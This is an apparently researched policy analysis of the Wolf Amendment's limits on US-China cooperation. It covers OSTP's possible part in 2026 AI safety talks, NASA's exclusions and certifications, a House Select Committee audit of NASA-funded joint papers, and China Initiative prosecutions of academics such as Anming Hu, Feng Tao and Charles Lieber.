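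Certification did not settle the constitutional dispute. A president who agrees with Seitz can treat it as optional for diplomacy, though members of Congress may still consider every uncertified meeting a violation. OLC's view is not unique to the Obama administration. During President Trump's first term, the State Department asked about a law against the Palestine Liberation Organization's office in Washington. Justice Department lawyers wrote that they had initially advised, consistent with OLC's earlier position, that such restrictions encroached on the president's authority.

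### What this means for official AI talks

The clause binds only the offices it names, which do not include the Treasury or the State Department. Both can negotiate with China about AI without certifying anything, just as they ran the Strategic and Economic Dialogue in 2011 while OSTP got into trouble for attending. Even within the White House, the ban does not cover the staff of the National Security Council. The council and the State Department jointly led the American side of an earlier official AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

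In 2026 the Treasury took over, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026), a report on the talks in New York that September, mentions only one other American official, the trade representative Jamieson Greer. A senior official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the two men were "the point guys on China".

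OSTP's part is less clear. *A Closer Look at Who's in the U.S. Delegation to China* lists OSTP director Michael Kratsios as a member of Trump's delegation. In September he warned publicly that the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). None of these accounts places Kratsios or his staff in the AI talks themselves, or mentions a certification or any other legal basis on which OSTP might have joined. In mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff their planned channel for AI incident warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

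If Kratsios joins, he could cite OLC's opinion to defend both the talks and the staff work behind them. Certification would be harder to obtain, because it would be difficult to show that a serious conversation about how advanced AI systems fail meets the "no risk" standard.

The incident channel fits the certification procedure even less well. OSTP could not give 30 days' notice before sending an urgent alert about a dangerous model, so it would have to certify the whole channel in advance, even though the channel's purpose would be to pass on information that bears on security. Seitz's opinion is more useful here. OSTP had asked her whether Holdren could meet Chinese officials and experts about emergencies such as the nuclear accident then unfolding in Japan, and she called such meetings "quintessential diplomatic activities". The government could also avoid the question by having the Treasury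 or the State Department run the channel.

OSTP's legal position would be weaker after an agreement. Suppose the two governments agreed on a common test for dangerous capabilities in AI models. In OLC's view, OSTP could help negotiate the test and later check whether China was applying it. But if OSTP paid for a meeting at which American AI companies worked out how to run the test, that meeting would be much like the energy conference in Seitz's example, for which Congress may withhold the money. The Commerce Department, which already has a centre for evaluating AI models, could host the meeting without breaching the clause.

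## How has NASA applied the ban, and has it worked?

NASA has turned away people whom the Wolf Amendment does not cover, and for years it barely checked whether the grant holders the amendment does cover were complying. One reason may be that turning people away is much easier. A guard can see a Chinese passport at the gate of a NASA centre, but someone has to search for a joint paper, which may appear years after the grant.

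### The Kepler conference

In September 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center in California refused to register six Chinese postdoctoral researchers for a conference on its Kepler telescope. An Ames employee told applicants by email that federal law forbade the centre to host "any citizens of the People's Republic of China", including those already working at other American institutions. But the clause's ban on visits applies only to "official Chinese visitors", and a postdoc at Yale does not represent the Chinese government.

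Ji Wang, one of the six, was such a postdoc. His supervisor, the astronomer Debra Fischer, threatened to pull her team out of the meeting, according to Physics World's *Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*. Geoffrey Marcy of Berkeley, another leading planet hunter, threatened to stay away too. Members of the organising committee wrote to NASA, calling the bans "deplorable" and saying they would have looked for another venue if they had known.

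Wolf agreed with the scientists about the law. In *Wolf Letter to NASA's Bolden Correcting Record on Restrictions Involving Chinese Nationals* (2013), he told NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, that his clause did not restrict individual Chinese citizens unless they were acting for their government. He suspected that Ames had confused it with a temporary restriction on foreign visitors, which Bolden had introduced that year after security lapses at two NASA centres. Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013) also traced the refusals to this temporary policy, which applied to citizens of eight countries, although the letters to the scientists cited Wolf's clause. The policy was no longer in force by then, but AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that December that the organisers had thought it was. A NASA spokesman attributed the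 refusals to "extreme caution".

Bolden replied two days after Wolf's letter. In *Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation* (2013), he blamed mid-level managers at Ames who had not consulted headquarters, and promised that the six could reapply once the government shutdown, which had closed most of NASA, ended. On 21 October a co-organiser confirmed that they were welcome to register (Sheridan, 2013, *Chinese no longer banned from NASA astronomy meet*). The boycott was called off, and the conference opened on 4 November.

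Bolden also mentioned that the managers had been through "a period of significant concern and scrutiny from Congress" over foreign visitors. Much of that scrutiny came from Wolf. In his letter correcting Ames's reading of the law, Wolf also called the centre "a rat's nest of inappropriate and possibly illegal activities" and complained that the Justice Department had declined to prosecute some of its staff over alleged leaks of controlled technology. The Union of Concerned Scientists accused him of shirking responsibility for the effects of his own ban. The criticism is only partly fair, because the managers misread a clause that was reasonably clear on this point. But managers could expect trouble from Congress if they wrongly admitted a Chinese visitor, while they would probably have to apologise at worst if they wrongly excluded one. Those incentives will tend to make managers apply the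 ban too widely, whatever its wording.

### The exclusion of September 2025

Twelve years later, on 5 September 2025, NASA deliberately began shutting out Chinese citizens, even those with valid American visas. Until then they could not join its staff, but they could work on its research as contractors or students, according to RTHK's *Nasa blocks Chinese citizens from space programmes* (2025). Freedman and Wattles reported in *Trump admin escalates space race with China* that Chinese citizens could no longer enter NASA's buildings, join video calls with NASA colleagues or use its supercomputers, which are essential for much climate research. The restrictions also covered NASA-funded meetings, in person and online.

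Two people at NASA told Freedman and Wattles that the change affected hundreds of researchers, many of them funded by NASA. A spokesperson put the number below 100. When the American Institute of Physics (AIP) asked for details and numbers, NASA said only that it had taken "internal action" to secure its work, according to AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025).

The Wolf Amendment does not require this exclusion, because it depends on affiliation rather than citizenship, as Caltech tells its staff. Wolf told Bolden in 2013 that any bar on Chinese nationals at NASA's centres was "entirely an agency policy". Together, the two sets of rules can produce odd results. For example, a Chinese astronomer visiting an American university from a German one could probably work on a NASA-funded project there, under the guidance in Northwestern University's *NASA compliance updates*. However, the same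 person could not join a video call with the project's partners at NASA under the 2025 exclusion.

In 2013 Bolden could fix the problem by pointing to the law, which NASA had misread. In 2025 NASA was using its own control over its buildings and networks, not misreading the law, and its leaders were talking about a race with China to the Moon. When Freedman and Wattles asked for the reason, the press office sent them a post on X in which the acting administrator, Sean Duffy, wrote that China was not going to the Moon "with good intentions". His argument was about China's government and gave no reason to think that the researchers who lost their access had done anything wrong.

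### What NASA has cleared

In 2026 NASA told Congress that it had issued fewer than 50 certifications under the Wolf Amendment, or fewer than four a year since Congress added the procedure. The certifications covered conferences, bilateral meetings, research, and cooperation in science and aeronautics.

One contact that NASA cleared concerned Chang'e-4, the Chinese probe that made the first landing on the far side of the Moon in January 2019. The two space agencies discussed how NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which was already circling the Moon with a camera, might observe the landing site. Patrick Besha, a NASA adviser quoted in The Space Review's *Defanging the Wolf Amendment*, said there had been no formal agreement. NASA had simply noted that its orbiter would be passing around the time of the landing and asked whether the two sides could do something with that. The contact still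 went through the Wolf Amendment's procedure.

NASA has also coordinated with China to avoid collisions between spacecraft orbiting Mars. China's Tianwen-1 probe entered orbit there in February 2021, when several American spacecraft were already orbiting the planet, and operators need to know where one another's craft are. Bill Nelson, who ran NASA under President Biden, later cited this coordination at a congressional hearing as an example of what the Wolf Amendment allows after a security review and notice to Congress, according to the website Space Explored.

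China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back about 1.7 kilograms of lunar rock and soil in December 2020, and China later invited foreign scientists to apply for samples. In late 2023 NASA certified that researchers it funded could apply. This permission covered only the Chang'e-5 samples and left the general ban in place. In April 2025 China's space agency announced loans of the samples to several foreign institutions, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States.

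These three contacts were unusually easy to clear. The first two mostly required the agencies to share times and positions, and in the third the valuable material travelled from China to the United States. None required NASA to show Chinese engineers how to build anything. A jointly built instrument or a joint crewed mission would be much harder to clear under the "no risk" standard.

Space policy specialists disagree about what the small number of certifications means. At a 2019 panel, Mike Gold, who chaired an advisory committee on commercial spaceflight, argued that the clause required an FBI check and a notice to Congress, "two common sense steps", and was not a prohibition. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, accepted this reading of the text but said that "the effect of it has been to prohibit it". He said agencies did not like to ask because members of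 Congress had been so critical of those that tried.

The count cannot settle this, because it leaves out projects that nobody proposed. Some of the reluctance had little to do with the procedure. In October 2018 NASA's then administrator, Jim Bridenstine, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhang Kejian, who proposed that their staffs list possible joint projects. The following February Bridenstine said cooperation with China was "not a door I'm opening wide". The clause had not changed in those four months, so his caution must have had another cause.

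### The Select Committee's audit

The ban's supporters ask how so few certifications could have covered all the work that American scientists do with China. Select Committee chair John Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley questioned NASA in a letter dated 12 February (U.S. Congress, 2026). In May, the committee published the results of its own search in *Research Security for America's Future in Space*.

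Committee staff used Dimensions, a commercial database of scientific publications, and worked in stages:

1. They searched for papers from 2015 onwards that named NASA in their funding acknowledgements and whose authors all worked at American or Chinese institutions. They started in 2015, rather than 2011, to allow for the delay between a grant and the papers it pays for.
2. They checked the list of authors by hand.
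3. They read the acknowledgements and kept only papers that cited a NASA award number or stated that NASA had funded the research, which removed those that had merely used NASA's public data.
4. They left out papers with very long author lists, where a shared byline may not mean that two people have ever spoken.

The committee reports that its analysis identified over 2,000 publications in ten years, of which "hundreds" were actual or possible violations. It does not give a more exact figure in its findings. Without the total number of papers that NASA funded in those years, it is also unclear whether that count reflects widespread disregard for the rule or occasional lapses.

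The papers range from calculations about tides to robot swarms. One of the more troubling, from 2025, dealt with automated decision-making and had authors at Beihang University, which trains engineers for China's military. Beihang has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign bodies subject to export restrictions since 2001. NASA supported the work under a grant for autonomous cargo aircraft. The clause treats this paper and the one on tides the same way.

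Two papers are harder for NASA to explain because its own employees helped write them. A researcher at its Goddard centre co-wrote a 2020 plasma physics paper with the Harbin Institute of Technology, another university on the Entity List. A researcher at NASA headquarters wrote a 2026 paper on satellite imagery with colleagues in Seattle and at the University of Hong Kong. In most of the other cases, a professor might say that separate money paid for the Chinese collaboration, but a full-time NASA employee could hardly say that about work done on the agency's time. NASA could, however, have certified the collaboration.

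### Arizona State and Stanford

The committee's best-documented case concerns a 2024 paper on how iron behaves in the cores of planets. Arizona State University held the NASA grant and passed part of it to Stanford. The paper's only authors were at Stanford and a Chinese university, and they thanked NASA in the acknowledgements. The project's principal investigator then listed the paper in a report to NASA as a product of the grant, which makes it hard to argue that the acknowledgement was only a courtesy.

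After the February letter, NASA reviewed the grant's records. Arizona State had repeatedly certified that the project involved no collaboration with China, but according to the committee, NASA found that several of these certifications "appear to be false". NASA also acknowledged that a Stanford professor on the project had not disclosed a link to HPSTAR, a Beijing research centre. The centre belongs to the organisation that designs China's nuclear weapons and has been on the Entity List since 2020.

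The certifications may have been false without anyone at Arizona State lying. A grants officer in Arizona signed a certification that covered a professor in California, and may not have known about the professor's links or drafts. The committee wants NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, to find out who knew what and to refer the matter to the Justice Department if necessary. The committee's claims against both universities are still allegations.

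### How good is the evidence?

The committee's method works well for finding collaborations worth investigating, as the Arizona State case shows, but much less well for counting violations. Ropes & Gray point out that the committee itself treats a joint paper as a reason for further review rather than as a violation, although it presumes that NASA's grant paid for the joint work if the authors thanked the agency.

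That presumption fails if an author moved to China after finishing the research or had separate funding for the Chinese project, and a byline cannot rule out either. The law firm accuses the committee of ignoring both situations.

In an appendix on common objections, the committee replies that co-authors nearly always collaborate in some way. It argues that a published paper leaves out much of what its authors learned, such as which experiments failed and how they tuned their equipment, and that a partner in China picks this up during the collaboration. If an author contributed nothing, the committee says, the paper misrepresents who did the work. These arguments about how knowledge spreads are reasonable, but they do not show that NASA's money paid for the collaboration.

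The committee also notes that investigators have used publication records to obtain search warrants, which it calls "one of the highest legal thresholds in law enforcement". However, a warrant requires only probable cause, which is far less than proof.

The committee put some papers in a category of their own because it could not tell whether the ban applied:

| Joint paper | Source of the doubt | What would settle it |
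|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M, 2025, on satellite measurements | Two postdocs in Texas also listed Chinese institutions | The dates of their Chinese posts |
| University of Illinois and a British university's campus in Ningbo, 2024, on aerial vehicles | The campus operates under Chinese law but is not a Chinese state university | A ruling from NASA on joint-venture campuses |
| Purdue and a Nanjing university, 2023, on acoustic monitoring | The authors thanked NASA without giving an award number | Purdue's grant accounts |
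| University of Houston and a Chinese defence laboratory, 2019, on radar | The authors used Japanese satellite data | A ruling on whether public data makes work multilateral |

The committee recommends that NASA write clearer rules, which could resolve two of these. But it also says that NASA's guidance leaves "little room for ambiguity" and that universities therefore have no excuse. Ropes & Gray noticed this tension. The guidance is fairly clear about an ordinary paper by two people in two countries, but unclear about people and campuses that belong to both countries.

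The best evidence of weak enforcement is that NASA's programme managers did not systematically check the publications listed in grant holders' regular progress reports for Chinese co-authors. According to the House Select Committee on China, NASA has admitted deficiencies in its research security and has since set up an office dedicated to it. Moolenaar praised the agency's cooperation in the committee's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026).

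*NASA Clamp Down On China Co-Authorship* (Cowing, 2026) quoted a report in Science that NASA was telling some grant holders their papers with Chinese co-authors might have broken its rules. Rock-Torcivia reported that, according to Kristin West of COGR, an association of research universities, NASA had warned some universities of possible lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. NASA replied that it had applied the same restriction consistently since 2011. The written rule may well have stayed the same, but it would still seem much stricter to a professor who had never heard of anyone checking.

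### Has the ban met its aims?

Wolf wanted to keep American technology from China's military and to deny its government the rewards of cooperation. He also wrote to Bolden that he supported limits on new collaboration until China improved its human rights record and reduced its hacking and spying, so those changes may be another test of whether the ban has worked.

By that test the ban has failed. Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate whose case Wolf often raised, died in custody in 2017, and in 2026 Wolf and the Select Committee were still citing Chinese abuses and technology theft as reasons to enforce the clause. Beijing was always unlikely to change how it treated dissidents in order to work with NASA. Wolf can still defend the ban on the more modest ground that American taxpayers should not help a government that behaves this way. The ban serves that aim whenever NASA obeys it, regardless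 of its effect on Beijing.

The claim about technology is harder to judge. Critics point to what China has achieved without NASA. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) lists the Tiangong space station and the first soil samples from the Moon's far side, and reports that China plans a permanent lunar settlement by 2040. Todd Harrison, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a congressional commission in 2019 that the Wolf Amendment was "not slowing China down". He worried that excluding China might push it to build a rival coalition. China's Chang'e-4 lunar mission had already carried instruments from several other countries.

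China's space station programme was already under way when Congress passed Wolf's clause, though some critics go further and credit the ban with creating the Chinese station. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) says the United States passed the amendment, "so [China] built its own". But China launched its first small test station in September 2011, only five months after the clause passed, which is too little time to design and build one. China had also never been a partner in the International Space Station. The ban may have strengthened the case in Beijing for a larger station.

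Supporters answer that China's progress shows how much there is to protect. In the 2025 debate with Dan Hart, Dean Cheng argued for keeping the clause. He stressed that the military is involved throughout China's space programme, including in work at leading universities, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. He also doubted that Americans could work with Chinese partners without exposing themselves to hacking. Nelson, who was bound by the clause as administrator, called it "adequate" and "sufficient". The Washington Examiner's editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) called for strict enforcement.

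The security concerns behind the ban are good reasons for caution, but they do not show that it has prevented a leak. Wolf told Bolden that 16 of the 19 trade secret cases brought under President Obama involved Chinese nationals spying for Chinese institutions. He also cited an official warning that China wanted aerospace technology of the kind NASA develops. But a ban on joint projects does little to stop hackers and thieves, who do not need a cooperation agreement. The Select Committee cites a more relevant case, the professor in the University of Delaware's settlement, who it says was also the scientific lead on a Chinese radar satellite. It says only that the overlap "raises questions" about whether American-funded research helped the satellite project.

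Hart thinks the clause is redundant because export controls already prevent Americans from sharing sensitive space technology without a licence. He has a point about rocket engines and satellite parts. But export controls mostly don't cover basic research that scientists intend to publish, which is the research at issue in the committee's audit. The clause therefore adds restrictions that export controls don't, and their value depends on how much China gains from working on research that it could later read for free. The committee's argument about unpublished know-how is the most relevant here, though it would be more convincing with an example of such know-how reaching China through a NASA grant.

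The harms are no easier to measure, because nobody can count the projects that scientists dropped before writing them down. Some harms are visible. Climate researchers lost their supercomputer access in 2025, though under NASA's own policy rather than Wolf's clause, and American scientists waited years for permission to request Chang'e-5 samples. Hart's main complaint is about a less visible harm, that the clause rules out small, gradual projects that might build trust, because even a minor one requires a major change of policy.

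Judging whether the ban worked would require knowing what China's space programme would look like today if NASA had cooperated with it since 2011. China's success does not show that the ban made no difference, because China spent heavily on space throughout the period and could learn from other countries. It might have moved faster with NASA's help. The absence of a known leak from a joint NASA project also proves little, because there were hardly any such projects.

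Europe offers a rough comparison, since its space agencies have worked more closely with China than NASA has. The case for the ban would be much stronger if that work had led to European technology turning up in Chinese weapons, and much weaker if Europe had gained good data and lost nothing. The comparison is limited because European and American agencies hold different technology, and China may want some of it more than the rest.

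### The prospects for repeal

Few critics want unrestricted cooperation. Harrison told the commission in 2019 that Congress should consider repealing the clause, but that joint missions should still avoid exchanging technology or alienating America's existing partners. Weeden thought full repeal was "probably a bridge too far" and suggested that Congress relax the clause or list areas where cooperation would be welcome. Such a list would address his main worry, because an agency would no longer have to initiate the request.

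Congress has shown little interest in either idea. When Democrats took control of the House in 2019, they kept the clause in their first spending bill. In 2025, Payload found no sign that the debate had reached Congress, where the leaders of both chambers' space committees supported the ban. By 2026, members of Congress had instead introduced bills to widen the restrictions, and the White House budget office had cited the clause as an example in a proposed rule for federal grants generally, AIP reported.

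## What were researchers charged with, and did the charges hold up?

The Justice Department never defined what made a prosecution part of the China Initiative, and its public list of cases was incomplete. The fullest count comes from a database that three reporters published in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2021. They combined the department's announcements with court records and interviews, as The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* describes.

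The database lists 77 cases against about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Nineteen cases, a quarter of the total, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. That law covers ordinary trade-secret theft as well as theft for a foreign state, so an even smaller share of cases included an espionage charge. Roughly three in ten cases concerned research integrity, with prosecutors accusing someone of hiding foreign posts or funding but not alleging spying or theft. Prosecutors brought no such cases in 2018, but these made up about half of the new cases in 2020. Drawing on the same investigation, The Wire China reported that prosecutors had indicted about 20 US-based academics and charged only one with stealing secrets.

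By December 2021, about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Nearly two thirds still faced charges, and most of those were abroad or in hiding. Among the defendants whose cases had finished, convictions outnumbered dismissals and acquittals. A 2025 feature by AAJA Voices says that about 75% of cases had not produced convictions, which is misleading because that figure includes the pending cases.

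The database leaves out investigations that ended without charges, even where a university had already dismissed the scientist. The department also kept changing its list. Shortly after the reporters asked for comment, it removed 39 defendants from its website, including some whose cases had collapsed. Four of the six main cases below ended after the reporters published, so their count is too early to show how the research-integrity cases turned out.

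### What prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors mostly charged academics with wire fraud or false statements, and sometimes added tax offences. These crimes have little in common with espionage:

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | A scheme to obtain money or property by a material falsehood, using an interstate email, call or payment | 20 years |
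| False statement | A material falsehood, told knowingly and wilfully, in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction | 5 years |
| False tax return | Signing a return while knowing it to be wrong on a material point | 3 years |
| Undeclared foreign account | Wilfully failing to report foreign accounts that held more than $10,000 in total | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | Taking valuable information that its owner kept secret, for someone else's benefit | 10 years |
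| Economic espionage | Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign state or its agents | 15 years |

In a trade-secret case, prosecutors have to identify a secret and show that the defendant took it. This is difficult when the defendant does basic research and publishes the results. In a wire-fraud or false-statement case, they only have to show that the researcher lied about a relationship, even if all the research is public.

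Researchers can break this law without lying directly to a federal official, because it also punishes a person who causes someone else to make a false statement. They usually declare outside jobs to their universities, which then make promises to the agencies. But the person must act willfully, so carelessness is not enough. The Ninth Circuit's *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*, the standard jury instruction that judges use on the west coast, defines "willfully" as knowing both that the statement was untrue and that making it was unlawful.

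Finally, the lie has to be material, which means it could have influenced the decision it was meant to affect. A grant applicant who hides a second full-time job may have committed a crime, because the agency wants to know whether the applicant has time for the project, but lying about a hobby would not be a crime. A lie can be material even if the official did not believe it or read it.

### Anming Hu and the Wolf Amendment

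The Wolf Amendment has no criminal penalty, but in February 2020 prosecutors in Tennessee tried to punish an alleged breach of it by charging Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, with defrauding NASA. He became the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative.

The investigation had begun as a search for a spy. Judge Thomas Varlan recounts it in *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021). An FBI agent, Kujtim Sadiku, had received information that Hu belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. When Sadiku interviewed him in April 2018, Hu denied it, and Sadiku believed him. But Hu also mentioned his NASA grants, which Sadiku knew so little about that he had to look them up. Those grants became the basis of the case. Sadiku kept investigating and updating the university until at least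 late 2019.

In 2016 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave the university a $60,000 subcontract for Hu's work, and in 2018 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center added a $50,000 agreement. Prosecutors alleged that Hu had hidden a job at Beijing University of Technology, causing the university that employed him in the US to unknowingly give NASA false assurances that it was complying with the ban. They charged him with three counts of wire fraud, each based on an email or invoice the university had sent, and three counts of causing false statements, each based on the wording of an invoice.

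There was good evidence that Hu had a second job. His contract with the Beijing university for 2016 to 2018 promised about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year. He answered "no" on six annual disclosure forms in Tennessee when asked whether he worked for anyone else. The CV in his hiring file omitted the Beijing post, which was listed on a CV on his computer.

Other evidence suggested that Hu had made little effort to hide the job. His annual activity reports listed students from the Beijing university and papers that named it as one of his employers. The NASA investigator on the case had not read those reports, and Sadiku had not read all of them. It was also unclear whether the University of Tennessee's policy required Hu to declare the job. The policy gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to disclose, and two months' pay at the Beijing rate came to about $9,400.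 The provost testified that a part-time summer job paying less than $10,000 would not be a conflict of interest.

The university's interpretation of the ban hurt the prosecution most. The university added a paragraph to each assurance it sent NASA, stating that the restriction did not apply to "students, faculty and staff from non-Chinese entities" doing fundamental research. In its training slides, it told professors that it did not regard them as "entities of China". Hu received both the wording and the slides. NASA had already issued a circular extending the ban to Chinese universities, but prosecutors could not show that Hu had seen it, and neither of his contracts mentioned universities.

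Prosecutors had better evidence in emails from January 2016, when Hu was helping to write his first proposal to JPL. He attached a letter from a colleague in Beijing offering the use of equipment there. Yoseph Bar-Cohen, the JPL scientist leading the proposal, removed the reference to it and told Hu that "NASA does not allow such formal collaboration". A week later Hu offered the university another letter, from a laboratory in Hefei, and asked whether the university would take care of the China assurance. The grants office refused to include the letter. From then on Hu had reason to know that he could not use a Chinese laboratory for NASA work. But the exchange also counted in his favour, because someone trying to hide Chinese connections from NASA would probably not have volunteered two letters about them.

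By the time of the 2018 agreement, university officials knew that Hu might be in trouble. The administrator responsible asked the university's lawyers to check with federal agents whether she should sign, and was told to go ahead. Prosecutors then based one of their three wire fraud counts on the email used to send the agreement to NASA.

Hu was tried in June 2021. The jury deliberated over three days but could not agree, and Varlan declared a mistrial. One juror called it "the most ridiculous case", according to *Recent Case Developments Indicate Increased Judicial Scrutiny on China Initiative Prosecutions* (2021), an article by ArentFox Schiff, a law firm that was defending another accused professor. The government said it would retry Hu, but on 9 September Varlan acquitted him on every count, ruling that no rational jury could convict on the evidence.

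Varlan did not decide whether Hu's job had breached the Wolf Amendment. Hu's lawyers had argued that the ban was too vague to enforce, but Varlan held that this did not matter, because a scheme to trick NASA would be a crime even if the funding did not violate the ban. He acquitted Hu for two other reasons.

Varlan ruled partly on the ground that NASA had lost nothing. He relied on *United States v. Takhalov*, a 2016 decision by a federal appeals court in Atlanta, which distinguished deceiving people from defrauding them. In the court's example, a man who wants change for a dollar gets his neighbour to hurry over by claiming that his child is ill. He has lied to her, but he defrauds her only if the dollar he gives her for her four quarters is counterfeit. NASA had paid for research and received it, and its own investigator testified that the agency was satisfied. Prosecutors replied that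 NASA had bargained for research by someone who would not cause it to break the law. Varlan rejected this, citing a 1997 case in which the appeals court for his region had overturned the conviction of a NASA chemist who hid his ties to a contractor.

His other reason was that Hu did not know the rule. Prosecutors had no evidence that anyone in Beijing had worked on the NASA projects, so they had to prove Hu knew that merely holding a post there disqualified him. Everything his employer had told him suggested the opposite. He had also started answering "no" on the disclosure forms in 2013, more than two years before he first applied for NASA money, so he could hardly have been doing it to deceive NASA. The false-statement charges failed too, because Hu could not have knowingly caused a false invoice without knowing he was in breach.

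The point about knowledge is the more convincing of the two, because it would be hard to convict a professor of secretly breaking a rule that his university's grants office had told him did not apply. Whether NASA got what it bargained for depends on how the bargain is described, and an agency that may not legally fund certain work has an obvious interest in who does it. The university, which had dismissed Hu, gave him his job back in 2022.

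### Zhengdong Cheng and Simon Ang

Prosecutors won a conviction against another NASA-funded professor, Zhengdong Cheng, an engineer at Texas A&M University. He was arrested in August 2020 and charged with conspiracy, false statements and wire fraud. Prosecutors alleged that he had led a NASA project while hiding posts at Guangdong University of Technology and other Chinese institutions, and that he and his team had received nearly $750,000. In September 2022 he pleaded guilty to violating NASA regulations and falsifying official documents. The judge sentenced him to the 13 months he had already spent in jail and ordered him to pay a $20,000 fine and about $87,000 in restitution.

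Hu and Cheng were both professors with an undeclared job in China and a NASA grant that barred bilateral work. But Cheng pleaded guilty a year after Hu's acquittal, and his plea did not include the wire fraud charge. It also did not test the theory that had failed in Tennessee, because no jury heard the evidence and no judge had to decide what Cheng understood about the ban. A defendant who has been in jail for more than a year and can go home by admitting to lesser charges has a strong incentive to do so, even if he has a good defence.

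A third NASA-funded engineer, Simon Ang of the University of Arkansas, also pleaded guilty to something other than the original charge. In May 2020 prosecutors accused him of wire fraud for not disclosing ties to China, both to the university and in a NASA application. The law firm Hinckley Allen noted at the time that he had disclosed similar ties years earlier, which may have shown prosecutors that he knew the rule. He eventually admitted lying to an FBI agent about Chinese patents for his inventions and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. None of the three prosecutions produced a conviction for defrauding NASA.

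### Gang Chen

The case against Gang Chen, the MIT engineer who later gave up applying for federal grants, never reached trial. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 with wire fraud and with failing to report a foreign bank account, among other counts. According to Virginia Tech's summary for its researchers, the main allegation was that he had not told the Department of Energy about contracts, appointments and awards from Chinese bodies.

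A year later prosecutors told the court that they could no longer prove their case and dropped every charge. According to press reports, Energy Department officials had told prosecutors that Chen had no duty to list most of these connections when he applied in 2017, and that the department would have funded him even if he had. If so, the omissions were neither false nor material, and prosecutors could have checked this with the same officials before arresting him.

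### Feng Tao

Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, spent almost five years clearing his name. In the appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, Moritz (2024) traces the investigation to a dispute over authorship. A visiting scholar threatened to report Tao to the FBI as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. He ignored her, and she sent the FBI an anonymous tip, then more accusations in other people's names. The FBI found no spying, but it found that Tao had been negotiating for a second professorship.

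In 2017 Tao had applied for a post at Fuzhou University through the Changjiang Scholar programme, a talent scheme run by China's education ministry. The draft contract was for five years of full-time work, with a salary, a laboratory and a home on campus. He asked one colleague whether he could go part-time in Kansas, and admitted that staying silent "would definitely be problematic" if anyone looked into it. He asked another colleague about splitting his time, but told him the other university was German. In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of his university's annual form blank. He spent most of the months between December 2018 and his arrest the following August in China. But prosecutors never proved that he and Fuzhou had finalised a contract.

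They brought ten charges, which fell away in stages:

1. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped two.
2. In April 2022 the jury acquitted Tao on four and convicted him on the other four, three of wire fraud and one of making a false statement.
3. That September the trial judge, Julie Robinson, overturned the three wire-fraud convictions. Tao had been "deceptive", she ruled, but there was no evidence that he had obtained money or property by it, as Raymond reported for Reuters. The government appealed, then withdrew.
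4. In July 2024 the federal appeals court for the region reversed the false-statement conviction, by two votes to one.

Robinson had already sentenced Tao to time served and two years' supervision on that last charge, which concerned the blank form of September 2018. Writing for the majority, Moritz assumed that the form was false and asked which government decision it could have influenced. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had both funded Tao's projects based on proposals from 2017, and his university never applied for more money for him after he filed the form. The majority concluded that the form could not have influenced a decision because none was pending.

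The government also argued that the lie had kept the university from managing a conflict of interest on the science foundation's behalf. Moritz answered that the foundation's conflict policy covered only financial interests above $10,000 that the research might affect, and that prosecutors had offered no evidence that Tao had such an interest. The Department of Energy had no conflict policy. Prosecutors also said that both agencies had suspended Tao's grants when his conduct came to light. Moritz wrote that the agencies had suspended the grants after his indictment, and that the government "may not manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime".

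Judge Mary Briscoe dissented. She thought it was enough that agencies paying for a scientist's time would want to know that he had promised it to someone else, and both agencies were still paying when Tao filed the form. Her view is closer to how most people would think about the lie. But the majority insisted on an actual decision because otherwise almost any falsehood on an internal university form could become a federal crime once the university accepted a federal grant.

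The ruling gives other researchers limited protection. If Tao's university had submitted another proposal after he filed the form, the same blank section could have been material. The opinion also depends on what the jury saw. Prosecutors had chosen not to put the federal grant regulations in evidence and objected when Tao tried to.

### Charles Lieber and Song Guo Zheng

The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department and one of the few defendants without Chinese ancestry. He had signed a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology that offered up to $50,000 a month. In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict him on all six counts: two of making false statements, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a Chinese bank account.

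Prosecutors did not charge Lieber with wire fraud, so they did not have to show that anyone had lost money or that he had obtained a grant by deceit. They also had more direct evidence of lying than in the Hu and Tao cases. Lieber had misled Defense Department investigators who asked him about the Thousand Talents Plan. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, asked Harvard about his ties to Wuhan, he caused the university to send a false answer. In a recorded interview after his arrest, he told FBI agents that he had carried cash home from China and not declared it. In April 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution for unpaid tax.

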